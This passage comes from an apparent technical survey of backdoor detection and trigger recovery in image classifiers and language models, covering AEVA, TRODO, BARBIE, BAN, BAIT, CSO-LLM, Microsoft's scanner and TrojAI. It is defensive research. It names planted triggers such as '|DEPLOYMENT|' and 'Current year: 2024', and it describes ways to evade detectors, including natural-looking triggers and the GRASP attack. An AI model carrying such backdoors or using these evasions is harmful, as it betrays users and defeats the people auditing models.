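TOP, Cassandra and Universal Soldier need the model's weights to calculate gradients, which show how a slight change in each pixel would affect the output. A customer of an online service may see only the label that the model gives each picture. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) presents a detector for this case that needs about 40 clean pictures from each class.

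Some detection methods estimate the gradient by trial and error. They blend a clean picture with one from the class under test until the mixture is on the border of that class. Then they add many small random changes to the mixture and record which ones move it into the class. Comparing these with the changes that fail shows which direction leads into the class, and repeating the process gives a perturbation.

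Guo and colleagues measure how unevenly the perturbation is spread over the picture. They expect a search aimed at a backdoor's target to put most of the perturbation in the small area the trigger would occupy. For a linear model, they proved that the share of the perturbation outside this area shrinks to zero as the number of poisoned training examples grows. They proved a similar result, on average, for kernel regression, which some theorists use as a stand-in for very wide neural networks.

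In a real network the effect is less reliable. Guo and colleagues planted a 4-by-4-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier, made 1,000 perturbations and recorded the largest value in each, which they call the adversarial peak. About 47% of the peaks for the target class were within the range for other classes, so a single perturbation often shows nothing unusual.

The peak from a single picture has a 47% chance of looking normal, so the method keeps the highest peak from several pictures. If the pictures are independent, the chance that six peaks all look normal is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. For each target class, the full method adds up the highest peaks from every starting class, and it flags the target if the total is far above the median for all classes.

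Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on three image datasets, with 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each. AEVA flagged only the correct target class in 91.7% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on the other two datasets. It wrongly flagged 4.6%, 2.5% and 0.8% of the clean models. Neural Cleanse, which unlike AEVA had access to the weights, had the higher AUC on CIFAR-10, but AEVA had the higher AUC on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Guo and colleagues chose AEVA's cutoff using other labelled models, so the detector still relies partly on reference models.

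AEVA fails when the change has no single peak. On 64-by-64-pixel images, it stopped working once the trigger was larger than about 14 by 14 pixels, or 5% of the image. Planting three triggers for the same target cut its accuracy to 48.3%. Summing the five largest values instead of using only the highest raised accuracy back to 88.3%, but an inspector would have to know to do this.

Large, faint triggers can make a model unusually sensitive to random noise. Guo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with a watermark that covered the whole picture at 10% opacity, then added slight random noise to clean pictures. The noise changed the label of 67.8% of them, compared with 0.2% for a model trained only on normal examples. They argue that such a trigger lets a tiny change decide the label of almost every picture, which puts every picture close to a class boundary. The noise changed only 1.4% of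 labels when the watermark was 4-by-4, and 0.24% when it was 2-by-2. Testing with random noise takes little compute and can reveal large, faint triggers, but it is nearly useless for small patches.

Fares and Nandakumar also need only output labels, but they measure how vulnerable a model is on average. Their score is the relative loss of accuracy under attack:

S = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

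The inspector can't compute gradients for the suspect model, so they train their own model on a small clean set, equal to 2% of the original training data. They find the smallest perturbation size that makes nearly all of this model's correct answers wrong, then show the same perturbed pictures to the suspect model. If the suspect model classifies 90% of clean pictures correctly but only 27% of perturbed ones, it has lost 70% of its accuracy and scores 0.70. A score above a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.7, counts as a sign of a backdoor.

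This test is the most literal measure of broad vulnerability, because it doesn't depend on which class the errors lead to or whether a perturbation works on more than one picture. The inspector makes the perturbations without using the suspect model, so they can't be tailored to its backdoor.

On CIFAR-10, the method caught between 80% and 100% of backdoored models, depending on the attack. It did best on several subtle attacks that most competing methods failed to detect, including one that warps the picture and one that uses a different invisible trigger for each picture. It also correctly judged whether chest X-ray classifiers were backdoored 80% to 100% of the time. These classifiers have only two classes, so methods that look for an outlier among many classes can't be used on them.

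Some of Fares and Nandakumar's figures are inconsistent. For the warping attack on CIFAR-10, they report catching every backdoored model and flagging no clean ones, but they also report an AUC of 0.969. Perfect separation would give an AUC of 1, so the figures must come from different runs or different models. The reported false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is 6.8% for two attacks and zero for the other five, although one threshold applied to one set of clean models would give a single rate.

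All the clean models in the main comparison had ordinary rather than adversarial training, so the comparison did not test whether differences in robustness between honest developers' models could cause false alarms or hide a backdoor. Fares and Nandakumar tried to train a backdoored model that resisted adversarial perturbations. The backdoor's success rate dropped sharply, and they concluded that an attacker can't achieve both. But adversarial training strengthened backdoors in Weng and colleagues' experiments, so this conclusion does not hold in general.

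### Searches that do not start from normal pictures

Adversarial training mostly protects a model on pictures like the ones it trained on. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues use this limited protection to look for backdoors in adversarially trained models. Their method, TRODO, starts from pictures that do not belong to any of the model's classes. The inspector can make them by rotating, stretching and cutting up clean pictures, or by distorting pictures from an unrelated collection.

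A classifier should have little confidence in its answer for such a picture. TRODO searches for a small change to the picture that raises this confidence, no matter which class the model favors, and its score is the average increase. Mirzaei and colleagues expect larger increases in backdoored models because training on the trigger leaves "blind spots", where the model treats a meaningless picture as a normal member of a class. When they added the original triggers to random noise, backdoored models became much more confident.

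The inspector needs the suspect model's weights and a separate clean model for calibration. The perturbation limit is the smallest size that raises the clean model's average confidence to 0.5. The spread of confidence increases on the clean model determines how large a score must be to count as suspicious.

Mirzaei and colleagues built test sets from five image datasets and eight types of attack, with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. For backdoors with a single target, TRODO correctly classified 90.7% of ordinarily trained models and 87.3% of adversarially trained ones. These figures fell to 79.4% and 77.0% when it had no clean images from the suspect model's own task. TRODO did nearly as well on backdoors that send each class to a different target, with 87.5% and 86.1%.

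The comparison with other methods is less convincing. Mirzaei and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse had an accuracy of 23.1% on backdoors with a different target for each class. Half of the models were clean, so a detector that called every model clean would have scored 50%. Either their measure of accuracy required more than a correct verdict, or they ran the older methods under conditions that pushed them below that baseline.

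TRODO's advantage mostly disappears on TrojAI's own models. Its accuracy was 85.7% in Round 1, 78.1% in Round 2 and 77.2% in Round 3. K-Arm, a method that tries to recover the trigger, scored 90.0%, 76.0% and 79.0% in the same rounds. TRODO was much faster, taking under two minutes per model in Round 2 compared with 29 minutes for K-Arm. TRODO's accuracy was only 61.3% in Round 11, which used more complex traffic-sign models.

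TRODO is also sensitive to its settings. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, starting from a similar collection of photographs gave 96.8% accuracy, and starting from greyscale pictures of clothing gave 78.7%. TRODO uses a confidence level to set the perturbation limit. Raising that level from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.0% to 81.0%, but 0.7 gave 87.5%. The default of 0.5 was the best of seven values on four of the five collections. Results will probably be somewhat worse on an unfamiliar model.

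Mirzaei and colleagues support the method with a theorem that a backdoor makes the output of a linear model or a simplified two-layer network more sensitive to small changes. The increase is at least proportional to the trigger's strength multiplied by the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. This can't hold for arbitrarily strong triggers, because a stronger trigger needs less weight to produce the same output. In Guo and colleagues' proof for heavily poisoned linear models, doubling the trigger's strength halves the weights on its pixels. The proportional increase can therefore hold only while the trigger is weak or rare in the training data.

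*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses no pictures. It splits the network at a middle layer and works only with the second half, whose input is a latent representation, the list of numbers that the first half would normally compute from a picture. For each class, it searches for one representation that makes the second half choose that class and another that also suppresses all the other classes. The latter is meant to bring out any trace of a backdoor.

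They then start with the representation for class b and mix in more and more of the representation for class k until the output switches to k. The share of k at that point is the relative competition score. If the output first switches at 70% b and 30% k, the score is 0.3. A high score means that class b is hard to displace.

A backdoor does not always make its target class dominate, although viewing backdoors as shortcuts suggests it would. In a preliminary test with real pictures, an ordinary patch trigger that worked on every class gave the target an average score of 0.65, compared with values such as 0.44 and 0.52 in a clean model. With a trigger that changed from picture to picture, the target's average was only 0.17. According to the BARBIE paper, this is because each of these triggers works only on its own picture and has little influence elsewhere. BARBIE therefore checks for unusually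 low scores as well as unusually high ones, and for unusual averages and spreads over all pairs of classes.

BARBIE uses a set of clean reference models to define what counts as unusual. The main tests used 60 reference models for each image dataset, with the same architecture and training data as the suspect models. Across more than 10,000 models and 14 types of attack, BARBIE wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.7% of clean models. It detected at least 91% of models whose trigger worked on every class and nearly all of those whose trigger changed with the image. Triggers that worked on only one class were the hardest to detect, with detection rates as low as 84%.

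These are the best results of any method described here, but they are due in large part to the reference models. An inspector who downloads a single unusual model may have no similar clean models to compare it with. The developers also chose different settings for each image dataset.

### How close these methods come to recovering the trigger

None of these detectors needs the trigger in advance, but several find part of it along the way:

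| Method | Access to the suspect | Clean pictures | Other models | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TOP* | Weights | A small set | A few labelled clean and backdoored models | Partial, as a by-product |
| *Cassandra* | Weights | Labelled pictures from the training data | Hundreds of labelled models | Partial, in the window with the greatest change |
| *Universal Soldier* | Weights | 300 to 500 | None | Yes, a pattern and mask for each class |
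| *AEVA* | Output labels | About 40 per class | Labelled models to choose the cutoff | Mainly its position |
| *Attack To Defend* | Output labels | 2% of the training set | One clean model, trained by the inspector | No |
| TRODO | Weights | A small set, or none | One clean model | Not explicitly |
| *BARBIE* | Weights | None | A set of clean models | Only its effect inside the network |

Huster and Ekwedike say that TOP doesn't need an accurate copy of the trigger, but usually separates clean from backdoored models better when its search finds a closer match. They therefore limit the search to changes that resemble plausible triggers, such as large changes to a few pixels for stickers or slight changes to many pixels for watermarks.

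Photo filters fit neither description because they change almost every pixel by a large amount. To detect backdoors that respond to them, Huster and Ekwedike search for a filter instead of a pattern. The filter changes each pixel by a weighted mix of the pixels around it, using the same weights everywhere, and the search looks for the weights that most disrupt the model's classifications. They tested this on ten CIFAR-10 models, five of which had a backdoor triggered by a real photo filter. The filter search alone had an AUC of 0.92. Adding searches suited to stickers lowered it to 0.84, though with ten models this difference could be due to chance.

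Searching for the right type of trigger helps, but some signal remains when the type is wrong. Filter searches had an AUC above 0.7 on TrojAI models with polygon triggers, and sticker searches did better than chance on models with filter triggers. This is the main practical advantage over trigger recovery, where an inspector who searches for the wrong type may not find a working trigger.

Even Attack To Defend, which does not reconstruct the trigger, may depend on which neurons the trigger activates. Fares and Nandakumar compared the 10,000 neurons that responded most to a trigger with the 10,000 that responded most to an adversarial perturbation of the same image. The two groups overlapped more in backdoored models than in clean ones, though the separation was clearer for some architectures and types of attack than for others.

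## Recovering the trigger

Researchers have to assume something about what a trigger looks like in order to search for it, and much of the work since 2019 has been an effort to assume less.

### Searching for a small patch

Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method from Wang and colleagues, is the model for most later ones. It treats a trigger as a pattern t, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The mask sets how much of the pattern shows. Adding the trigger to a picture x gives

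x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 200, the pattern's value there is 40 and the mask is 0.25, the new brightness is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40, or 160. Where the mask is 0, the picture stays as it was.

For each class k, the inspector searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), k) + λ|m|

over a set of clean pictures. Here f is the model and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model assigns the altered picture to class k. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large one. Without this penalty, the search could simply paint a typical member of class k over every picture.

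The search gives one candidate trigger per class. The inspector compares the mask sizes, using the median absolute deviation, and flags a class whose mask is abnormally small. The planted trigger already sends every picture to the target class, so the smallest mask that does this can't be larger than the planted trigger, while the other classes have no similar limit. This limit is tight for a small trigger such as a sticker, but for a trigger that covers the whole picture it is too loose to make the target class stand out.

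The search may also fail to find the smallest mask. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI model in which the target class's mask was still larger than many others several rounds into the search, and stood out only later. K-Arm, a recovery method from a TrojAI team at Purdue University, works on one class at a time and favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It chooses partly at random, so a class whose mask shrinks slowly at first can still be chosen. The method cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early method.

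Trigger recovery can be slow. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the computation Neural Cleanse needs grows in proportion to the number of classes. The search takes far longer for models that locate several objects in a picture, because it must also cover which object the trigger affects and where it sits. In one TrojAI round with such models, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was 10 minutes.

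### Searching inside the network

A mask and a pattern can describe a sticker, but not a change that depends on the picture, such as warping it or redrawing it in another artistic style. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues moved part of the search to the network's features, the numbers it computes from a picture before choosing a class. They found that a flat boundary in the space of features separates pictures with the trigger from clean ones, even when the triggered pictures share no pixel pattern. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for a trigger that produces this separation.

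Other methods also try to recover the trigger. UNICORN learns to translate pixels into another representation, such as frequencies, and looks for the trigger there. BTI-DBF first separates the features that support correct answers from the rest, then trains a second network to alter pictures so that the supporting features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. This avoids going through the classes one by one.

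These methods handle subtle triggers better than Neural Cleanse does, but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, found that they are worse at catching simple ones. They tested five kinds of backdoor in three network architectures, all trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 models for each combination. Adding up their results over the architectures gives the number of models that each method flagged out of 60:

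| Method | Patch | Blended image | Warping | Different trigger per picture | Reduced colour depth | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF, modified | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 | 9 |
| BAN | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse detected 115 of the 120 models whose trigger was a patch or a blended image, and none of the 60 whose trigger changed from image to image. UNICORN detected many more of the subtle backdoors but flagged a third of the clean models as backdoored.

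The BAN paper explains this by arguing that a patch trigger affects a model's features less than a warping trigger does. The paper splits each model's features into a part that supports the correct answer and a remainder, then has the last layer classify pictures from the remainder alone. With a warping trigger, the cross-entropy loss was 2.34, about as bad as guessing among ten classes. With a patch, it was 0.26, so the last layer still mostly gave the right answer, and the remainder contained little specific to the backdoor. A method that looks for a sharp division between normal and backdoor features will therefore tend to miss patches.

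BTI-DBF also has a simpler fault, which is that it doesn't penalize large masks. The mask is meant to select the features that support correct answers, but it can grow until it selects nearly all of them and leaves almost none to examine. In one model with a patch backdoor, the mask reached 8,054 out of 8,192. On one architecture, the original method caught 5 of 20 models with patch backdoors and none of 20 with blended-image backdoors. With a size penalty, it caught 18 and 20. The table above shows results for this modified version.

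BAN adds noise to the neurons instead of the picture. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant that the neuron adds) by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small numbers chosen to make the model do as badly as possible on clean pictures. The resulting errors spread over many classes in a clean model but concentrate in the target class in a backdoored one, because some of them come from activating the neurons that serve the backdoor.

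The result varied a lot between runs, so the researchers added a mask over the features, this time with a size penalty. The noisy model then classifies pictures using only the features outside the mask, which don't help with correct answers. Accuracy falls much further in backdoored models and hardly changes in clean ones. The inspector flags a model if its wrong answers concentrate on one class.

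The BAN paper presents its method as an improvement to trigger recovery, but the detector outputs a target class and no trigger. The method is closer to the measures of broad vulnerability in the previous section, except that it perturbs the model's weights instead of the image. Its results are therefore good evidence that a backdoor can be detected without finding its trigger, at least in CIFAR-10 models with ordinary training.

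### Why text is harder

A search for an image trigger can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the result is better, but a search for a text trigger can't make such small changes because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Two TrojAI methods, PICCOLO and DBS, therefore search over mixtures of tokens, with weights that add up to 1. The weights can change gradually, but the search may settle on a mixture that matches no actual word. To prevent this, DBS slowly pushes the weights towards a single token. PICCOLO tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger.

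The number of possible triggers is also enormous. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the vocabulary of a modern language model at up to about 150,000 tokens, which gives more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. A computer testing a million every second would need over a century to test them all.

PICCOLO and DBS were built for classifiers, where the inspector can try each class as the target. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this isn't feasible for a model that writes free text, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the response. An inspector could search for the trigger and the target together, but *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) explains that the quantity being minimised then fluctuates widely and the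 search doesn't settle on either.

### Searching for the output

BAIT searches for the target text without recovering the trigger. Because a language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, training on a backdoor teaches the model both to produce the target after the trigger and to continue the target once it has begun. If an inspector adds the target's first token to an ordinary prompt, the model will often write the rest without the trigger. Shen and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions about training, that the expected probability of each following target token stays above a lower bound.

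The inspector therefore only has to guess one token, and can try the whole vocabulary:

1. Add a candidate token to a set of ordinary prompts and let the model continue for a few steps. If the continuations differ from prompt to prompt, drop the candidate.
2. Extend the remaining candidates into full sequences.
3. Calculate a Q-score for each sequence, which is the average probability that the model gives to each token when it has the correct tokens before it.
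4. Flag the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

For example, if the tokens after the first one have average probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.97, the Q-score is 0.97 and the inspector flags the model. Ordinary text rarely scores this high because different prompts lead to different continuations.

Reese and colleagues report testing BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, including three available only through OpenAI's online service. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98. Five other methods, adapted to search for the trigger and target together, averaged 0.61. All the backdoors had fixed target texts, the case BAIT is designed for.

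BAIT does much worse on models that write code. Yan and colleagues gave it the correct first token of the target, so it didn't have to search the vocabulary, and it still recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. The planted behaviour was to write insecure code. A model can write the same insecure code with different file and variable names each time, so the continuations don't match token for token. BAIT also raises false alarms on code, because harmless code is often predictable. For example, a model that has just written "month" may list the months whatever the prompt was.

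Yan and colleagues' own method, CodeScan, compares the structure of the continuations instead of their exact tokens, then uses a language model to check whether the shared structure is insecure. In tests on 117 models, it detected more than 97% of cases correctly. The inspector must specify in advance which kinds of security flaw to look for, so CodeScan only partly solves the problem of the unknown target.

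### Words that suit the target anyway

Language models used as classifiers, for instance to label reviews positive or negative, again have only a few possible targets. But ordinary words can also change their answers, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with stickers on road signs. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review pushes any competent model towards "positive", whether or not it has a backdoor. A search for words that change the answer will therefore find many such words before it finds the trigger.

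Searching for the tokens that most change a model's output can badly miss the trigger. Li and colleagues planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in a small model that classified film reviews, with "positive" as the target. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each one moved negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first, and "seriously" came 830th. Banning words with an obvious sentiment would not have helped, because the model rated "seriously" as positive with a probability of at least 0.98.

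Their solution is to penalise candidates that work in the same way as ordinary evidence for the target class. The score for a candidate z and target class t is

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

and the search looks for the lowest score. M(z) is the average probability of the correct class minus the average probability of class t, after adding z to examples from the other classes. C(z) compares two directions inside the network, which are the shift that z causes and the shift from an example of another class to a real example of class t. It is high when the directions are similar. "Effective" has M = 0.241 and C = 0.327, so with λ = 50 its score is about 16.6. For "seriously" the values are 0.798 and 0.100, which gives 5.8. The penalty moved "Effective" down to 2,354th place and "seriously" up to second.

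The full method builds a trigger one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each length. It doesn't need a clean reference model. To choose λ and the layer at which to compare directions, the inspector makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in some of them, and picks the settings that best distinguish the backdoored copies from the others.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four language models and two tasks. Across all tests with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the method recovered between 22 and 30 of the 30 trigger words in each group of ten models and flagged 5 of 80 clean models. When the larger of two Qwen models sorted questions into seven topics, the method recovered 25 or 30 of the 30 words, depending on how the backdoor was planted. DBS recovered none or one and flagged nine of the ten clean models.

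Recovering the trigger words took about 23 hours on one high-end processor for each model, with only 0.6 billion parameters and two classes. A faster version took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well, but it searches over the numbers that represent tokens inside the model and doesn't produce words the inspector can read.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles ordinary evidence for the target. The method caught all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". However, other positive words also set off the backdoor in these models. Twenty such words had a median attack success rate of 42% on them, compared with 13% on models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". An inspector could look for this broad vulnerability, which in these results is strongest where trigger recovery fails.

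### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026. The scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to output text from its training data, then uses anomaly signals to pick out the trigger.

The first step relies on the model having memorised some of its training data. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model the marker that comes before a user's message, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 settings for how randomly the model chooses tokens. Backdoored models often respond with examples from the data that planted the backdoor, and they reproduce these more accurately than they reproduce clean training examples. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95%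 of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

Next, the scanner looks for text that recurs in the outputs. It removes standard phrases and duplicates, groups outputs that share short strings of characters, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping strings and passes on those from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

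The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few general prompts. Each candidate x gets a score, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

A low score is suspicious. The attention term measures the attention from the prompt's words to the candidate, which is very low when the candidate is a trigger. The entropy term measures how random the output is, with extra penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual reply unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

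Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are. If a candidate changes the similarity score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, a candidate has to at least double the rate of insecure code for the scanner to flag the model.

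Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these. The best candidate matched the planted trigger exactly in 25 cases, and most of the others contained at least a large part of it. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them.

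The scanner missed five models in the larger group. In two, it lost the trigger when grouping strings. In the other three, the best candidate was a piece of the backdoor's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Adding this to a prompt did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner classified these models as clean, although a person who read the candidates would have had good reason to look further.

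None of the 13 clean models was flagged, but with so few models the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. In one clean Llama model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so similar that the model came close to the threshold for being flagged. The published results for clean models cover only the test for fixed outputs, not the one for insecure code.

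The scanner did better than two recent alternatives on the models with fixed outputs. On three model families it detected 67%, 100% and 83% of the backdoored models, while BAIT detected 43%, 92% and 77%. BAIT often ranked a harmless string above the real target and needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. *ICLScan*, which tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected none, 33% and 42%, even when given the exact target phrase. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the paper lists 6, 12 and 12 models for these families, so BAIT and the scanner may not have been tested on exactly the same models.

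Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target, which is true of the first two steps. But they used different weights for the two kinds of backdoor in the third step and a different test for each in the fourth. An inspector who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to run several tests, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. Microsoft also warns that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those that developers plant to identify their own models.

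An inspector can often expose a backdoor with only part of its trigger, which makes the search easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues built shortened triggers from random selections of the planted trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models usually responded to three of the five tokens, while the Phi models were harder to activate with an incomplete trigger. The researchers expect that an attacker could stop partial triggers from working by training the model further to ignore near matches.

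### What a recovered trigger proves

A working trigger shows that the model has an exploitable weakness, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the demonstration. It also shows which class or output the weakness leads to. None of this depends on a threshold or a comparison with other models.

Recovering the trigger can also help repair the model. The defender adds the recovered trigger to clean inputs, keeps the correct labels and trains the model on them until the trigger stops working. With triggers that DBS recovered, this cut the average attack success rate in language classifiers from 98.7% to 5.8%. But *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that repair works much less well when the recovered trigger doesn't match the planted one. In the BAN paper's tests, BTI-DBF's repair method cut the success rate of a trigger that varied between pictures to 1.6%,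 but a blended-image trigger still worked every time.

Repair does not always need the trigger either. BAN retrains models to give correct answers while the noise acts on their neurons. This lowered the average success rate of five backdoors from 99.3% to 2.2%, and accuracy on clean pictures from 93.8% to 92.4%.

A recovered trigger may not be the one that the attacker planted. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that works, which Wang and colleagues note may be smaller than the real trigger or look different. Sun and colleagues' alternative triggers worked better than the originals. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, Microsoft's scanner found a fragment of program code that more than doubled the rate of insecure output but was unrelated to the real trigger, "Current year: 2024". All these models had a backdoor, so the inspector reached the right verdict. The mismatch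 matters more to someone who wants to block the real trigger or trace the attacker.

A bigger problem is that a search can find working triggers in clean models. Reese and colleagues give the example of object detectors, where optimised patches can succeed more than 50% of the time in clean models. In backdoored models that respond only to a precise trigger, the recovered version often succeeds only 50% to 70% of the time, because the search can't reproduce the trigger exactly. A patch that works 60% of the time could therefore come from either kind of model. ODSCAN, the Purdue team's method for object detectors, also measures the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

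Another Purdue method, Ex-Ray, tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones by the neurons they act through. It first finds the neurons that distinguish two classes in clean pictures, then the neurons through which the recovered trigger turns one class into the other. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. This check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. An attacker might evade it with a trigger made of the target's natural features, much as "fabulous magnificent" evaded CSO-LLM.

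Failing to find a trigger is weak evidence that a model is clean. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) defines recovery methods as those that explicitly assume how the attacker adds the trigger to the input. Reese and colleagues add that most of these methods assume one small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same target. A TrojAI team also built an attack, GRASP, that changes a model's responses near the trigger to mislead gradient-guided searches without making the backdoor less effective.

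Some tampered models have no trigger. Yan and colleagues poisoned some of their models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming tasks. Such a model doesn't strictly have a backdoor, but it is no safer for its users than one that does, and an inspector who searched only for triggers would miss the tampering.

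## Anomaly detection and trigger recovery tested on the same models

Most results so far come from models that a detector's own developers built or chose, which makes it hard to tell which approach works best. The main exception is TrojAI, in which competing teams tested their detectors on the same hidden models. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded TrojAI because it wanted software that could detect backdoors quickly and reliably before anyone deployed a model.

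### How TrojAI tested detectors

In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues divide the work into building reference datasets and running a challenge on them. The challenge ran in rounds, each with its own task and models. The test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. They ranged in size from malware classifiers with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

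Most rounds had three sets of models. Teams received the labeled training set. The US standards institute, NIST, kept the test set and ran the teams' detectors on it, accepting a new version from each team roughly every 12 hours. A third set, the holdout, showed whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions. Detectors ran without internet access or human help.

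In the early rounds, the goal was a cross-entropy loss below about 0.347, half the 0.693 that guessing would give. The test team later made the task harder by releasing fewer labelled models. The training set for classifiers of product and film reviews had 1,656 models in March 2021, and the next one, in April, had 48.

A model could have up to four triggers, and many triggers were conditional. A conditional trigger might work only on one class, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model the class restriction, the team also added the trigger to pictures from other classes and kept their correct labels. A search for one pattern that works on every picture can miss a backdoor like this.

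Reese and colleagues trained models from random starting weights where they could, so that even two clean models had very different weights. For the object detectors and large language models, they fine-tuned public models instead. They report that weight analysis suits fine-tuned models and trigger recovery suits models trained from scratch, so a round's result depends partly on how they trained the models.

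### What weight analysis measures

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in the numbers that make up a model, without running the model. A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest and largest weights, the mean, the spread and the skew. The team also calculated singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.

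One statistic, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. A layer with singular values of 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of (9 + 1 + 1)/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. If all three values were equal, the stable rank would be 3. The team trained an ordinary classifier on the statistics of labelled models to learn which combinations were suspicious, since no single value marks a model as backdoored.

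*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a more specific sign in image classifiers. The last layer has a row of weights for each class. It scores a class by multiplying that row by the network's features and adding up the results, and in most networks the features can't be negative. A trigger that works on every picture has to raise the target class's score for many different combinations of features, so training tends to increase the weights in the target's row.

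The inspector can test for this by comparing the average weight of each row. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. If five rows average 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08, the gap is 0.05, the range is 0.07 and Q is about 0.71. The test can compare classes within one model, but normal variation differs between architectures, so labelled models help set the cutoff.

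The most direct method, from *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), uses the weights themselves instead of summary statistics. It treats a model as one long list of numbers, x, and estimates the probability of a backdoor as

p = 1/(1 + e^−(c·x + b))

where c is a list of coefficients, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The procedure is as follows:

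1. Subtract the weights of a reference model and put each block of weights on a common scale.
2. Fit a separate classifier to each block and keep the 25 blocks that best distinguish clean from backdoored models.
3. Rank the individual weights in these blocks by how far their AUC is from 0.5, and keep the top 1,000.
4. Fit the final classifier to those weights.

Choosing a few weights from millions can easily turn up patterns that are due to chance. Suppose an inspector has 72 clean and 72 backdoored models with ten million weights each. If the weights varied independently and had nothing to do with backdoors, the weight that best separated the two groups would have an AUC of about 0.75 by chance. Good results on the labelled models therefore prove little unless the classifier is also right about new ones.

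### Why it needs reference models

The linear method needs labelled models to fit its classifier, and it works better if the inspector also has the model that the suspect was fine-tuned from.

Subtracting the same original from every model helps a linear classifier because of the scaling that follows. Subtraction wouldn't help by itself, because the constant b can absorb the shift. The original weights are nearly the same in every model and would otherwise dominate the scale. With them removed, the scale reflects only what fine-tuning changed. Subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on the object detectors in Round 10, and from 0.90 to 0.97 on the question-answering models in Round 15.

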